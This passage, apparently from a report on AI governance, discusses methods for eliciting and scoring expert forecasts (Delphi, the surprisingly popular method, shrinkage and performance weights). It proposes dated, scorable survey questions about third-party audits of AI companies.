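Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague or to change one's mind. Discussion can reveal that experts are answering different questions. Experts in the MIT Delphi study may have done this, because "pragmatic mitigations" could mean many different policies. An IDEA panel could have noticed the problem and agreed on one policy before answering again.

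Experts who revise their estimates can also come to agree more without becoming more accurate. Suppose an audit rule would cut incidents by 5%, and three experts estimate 10%, 20% and 30%. After seeing the others' answers, each moves halfway towards the average, to 15%, 20% and 25%. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates has halved, but the average is still 20%. The average improves only if the experts who are further from the truth move more. That might happen if the expert who said 10% describes a trial the others hadn't read about, and they lower their estimates to 12% and 14%, which brings the average down to 12%.

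Delphi seems to help overall. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. But many of these studies used simplified laboratory versions of the method, and they found no consistent evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other structured group methods. Hemming and colleagues report that IDEA also improves accuracy, but some of them helped to develop it, so independent tests would be more convincing. None of this shows whether the RAND panel became more accurate as it grew more sceptical, because nobody can score its answers.

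### Surprisingly popular answers

When most experts share a mistaken belief, averaging or revising their answers is unlikely to correct it. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking people for their own answer and for the share of others they expect to give each answer. The method selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

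Suppose 100 AI experts are asked whether hospital reporting systems capture most of the harm that patients suffer. The correct answer is no, since the American inspector general estimated that they capture about 14%. Sixty of the experts, who know mainly about aviation, say yes and expect 90% of the panel to agree. The other 40 have read about hospitals and say no, but they realise that few people know the finding, so they expect 75% to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 75%, or 84%. Only 60% said yes, so "no" is surprisingly popular and the method selects it, although it lost the vote.

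The "surprisingly popular" method asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then picks the answer that is more common than people predicted. It works when the experts who know the answer also know that others don't. Prelec and colleagues tested it on several hundred questions on subjects such as state capitals, skin diagnoses and art prices, and found that it made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote.

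The method can also favour a mistaken minority view. If 10% of a panel hold a fringe view and expect 20% to share it, while everyone else expects 2%, the average prediction is 3.8%. Actual support is higher than that, so the fringe view counts as surprisingly popular whether or not it is right. The method can't help if nobody has the relevant knowledge, which may be true of the effect of an audit law that no country has tried. Statements about what companies *should* do have no correct answer for the method to identify.

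The surprisingly popular method could still help check whether familiarity inflates ratings. A survey could ask experts whether a measure worked in a particular trial and how they expect other experts to answer. The surprisingly popular answer is the one that more experts give than the group predicted. If it is often more negative than the majority answer for well-known measures, some experts probably know about failures that their colleagues haven't heard of.

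### Shrinking forecasts and weighting proven forecasters

Forecasters in the social science trials tended to overstate effects, but their average forecasts were informative, so a simple correction can make the forecasts more useful. DellaVigna and Vivalt propose shrinking the forecasts and giving more weight to accurate forecasters. If *f* is the forecast, *b* is a benchmark such as zero or the average effect in similar trials, and *λ* is the share of the gap to keep, the corrected forecast is

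$$f^{*}=b+\lambda(f-b)$$

Suppose two people forecast that a reminder will raise vaccination by 4 and 10 percentage points, and the true effect is 2. Their simple average is 7, which is 5 points too high. In earlier trials, the mean squared error was 4 for the first forecaster and 16 for the second. If their errors are independent and average zero, the best weights are inversely proportional to these figures, or 80% and 20%. The weighted average is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10, or 5.2. Setting *b* to zero and *λ* to 0.5 halves this to 2.6, which is only 0.6 points too high. These figures are invented. In practice, researchers should estimate *λ* after applying the weights, because accurate forecasters may exaggerate less and need less shrinking.

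Shrinking helps less when the exaggeration is extreme. In the booster trial, halving the experts' forecast of 6.6 points for the free-ride reminder would have reduced the error from 5.6 points to 2.3, but a prediction of zero would still have been closer. Shrinking every forecast by the same proportion towards the same benchmark also leaves the ranking unchanged, so the free-ride reminder would still have come first.

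The Social Science Prediction Platform recommends shrinking forecasts towards "realistic benchmarks", which need not be zero. If similar reminders had raised vaccination by two points on average, keeping half the gap between forecast and benchmark would turn a forecast of 6.6 points into 4.3. To choose *λ*, researchers need past forecasts and their results. AI governance has almost no such pairs, but experiments in which auditors look for planted faults could show how much experts overestimate what auditors find.

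The panel could include forecasts from AI models, whose accuracy can be measured. Vivalt found that such models predicted trial results more accurately than even the average effect found in other papers did. The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, whose first round opens in December 2026, will score computer models on how well they predict unseen trial results. The organisers warn that models trained on published studies will reflect publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results. A model could therefore exaggerate the effects of governance measures for much the same reason as an expert who has read the same journals.

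### A survey item rewritten as forecasts

The questions below replace the statement "third-party audits would reduce risk" with one dated forecast for each step of the outcome chain. The first, second and fourth concern the six companies that agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. The third and fifth would need new experiments.

| Step | Forecast | Comparison | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
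| Adoption | What percentage of the companies will have publicly named an outside auditor by 30 June 2027? | Other companies with published safety frameworks | Company websites and filings, archived that day |
| Compliance | What percentage will have let an auditor test a new model before its release by 31 December 2027? | The same other companies | Signed statements from the auditors |
| Detection | How many of 100 planted faults will auditors find in two weeks, in a test ending by 30 September 2027? | Auditors randomly assigned to deep access or to public access only | A sealed list of the faults |
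| Changed conduct | What percentage of the serious faults that auditors report in 2027 will the companies fix within 90 days? | Serious faults that the companies' own teams find | Repeat tests on day 90 |
| Less harm | How many percentage points will separate the interview rates of men and women in December 2028? | 100 employers randomly chosen for audits of their hiring software in 2027, and 100 with no audit until 2029 | Matched test applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex |

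Experts would give a low, middle and high value for each group, so that researchers could score both the levels and the difference between groups. They should type their answers to avoid the slider effect that DellaVigna and colleagues found. The survey should also include the original statement before the forecasts, so that researchers can check whether experts who agree more strongly with it expect larger effects.

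The detection and harm questions are fair tests because they rely on random assignment. The companies that signed the agreement may differ from the others in many ways, so the adoption and compliance questions mainly test whether experts can predict what companies do. A company may also find its easiest faults itself and leave the hard ones to the auditor, which would make auditors' findings look slower to fix.

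Breaking the statement into steps also lets researchers check an expert's reasoning before any results are in. An expert who expects auditors to find 30% of serious faults and companies to fix half of those has implied that audits directly remove 15% of serious faults. If the same expert predicts that audits will cut harm by 60%, researchers can ask about the difference, which a rating on an agreement scale would not have revealed. The expert may have a good explanation, such as that companies search harder for faults before an auditor arrives, as Anthropic did before METR's review.

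### Choosing the test questions

Test questions need to come from the experts' own field. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* describes an early experiment in which teachers at a technical institute did significantly better than students on technical questions. General-knowledge questions would not have separated the two groups in the same way, so they would be a poor way to choose AI experts.

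The answers must also be unavailable to the experts, which rules out most published results. These questions would be suitable if experts answered before the results came out:

- If researchers recheck the 391 New York employers, how many will now have published a bias audit?
- How many serious incidents will developers report under California's law in 2027?
- In a new trial of phishing training at a hospital, how many percentage points will separate the click rates of trained and untrained staff?
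- In what share of the company accounts that an American regulator re-examines next year will it find a serious fault in the original audit?
- How much more often will novices complete a laboratory task with a model whose safety filters are off than with the same model with its filters on?

The list draws on several fields so that one surprise doesn't affect every answer. It includes both levels and differences between groups, because an expert can estimate one well and the other badly. Weights based only on success rates would have heavily penalised the virologists in the Active Site trial, although their forecasts implied almost the same effect of AI as the superforecasters'.

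A full version would need perhaps 15 to 20 such questions, and Cooke and colleagues say that finding good ones takes deep knowledge of the subject. They recommend interviews or supervised sessions, and discourage mailing a questionnaire to a long list of experts and hoping that enough reply. They consider qualified analysts even harder to find than the time required. A panel of 20 experts who each spend half a day would cost far more than a quick survey like the one from 2023.

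### Early results and the harms that matter

The most serious objection to this approach is that the outcomes researchers can score soon may not be the harms that matter most. The harm question in the rewritten item concerns discrimination in hiring because such discrimination is common enough to measure. A similar question about whether audits prevent biological attacks or loss of control over AI could not be scored within two years. Experts who do well on the scorable questions would also gain influence over the unscorable ones, although nobody would know whether they were more accurate on those too.

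Performance weights can make a panel less accurate if skill on the test questions doesn't carry over to the question of interest. Suppose 20 experts have equally large errors on that question, and the errors of any two correlate at 0.3. By the formula for correlated experts, the error variance of their simple average is about a third of a single expert's. Giving all the weight to one expert for an irrelevant skill roughly triples the panel's error variance.

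DellaVigna and Vivalt saw forecasting skill carry over from one trial to another, which is some reason for hope, but the results of those trials arrived fairly soon. The 2022 tournament on threats to humanity couldn't test whether skill on short-term questions extends to catastrophes.

A regulator can calculate the panel's answer with both equal weights and performance weights, without first deciding whether skill on test questions carries over. If both answers rank audits above staged release as a safeguard against biological attacks, the choice of weights doesn't affect the decision. If the answers differ, the equal-weight answer is the safer default for harms that no test question resembles, and the regulator should ask the best-scoring experts what evidence led them to a different view.
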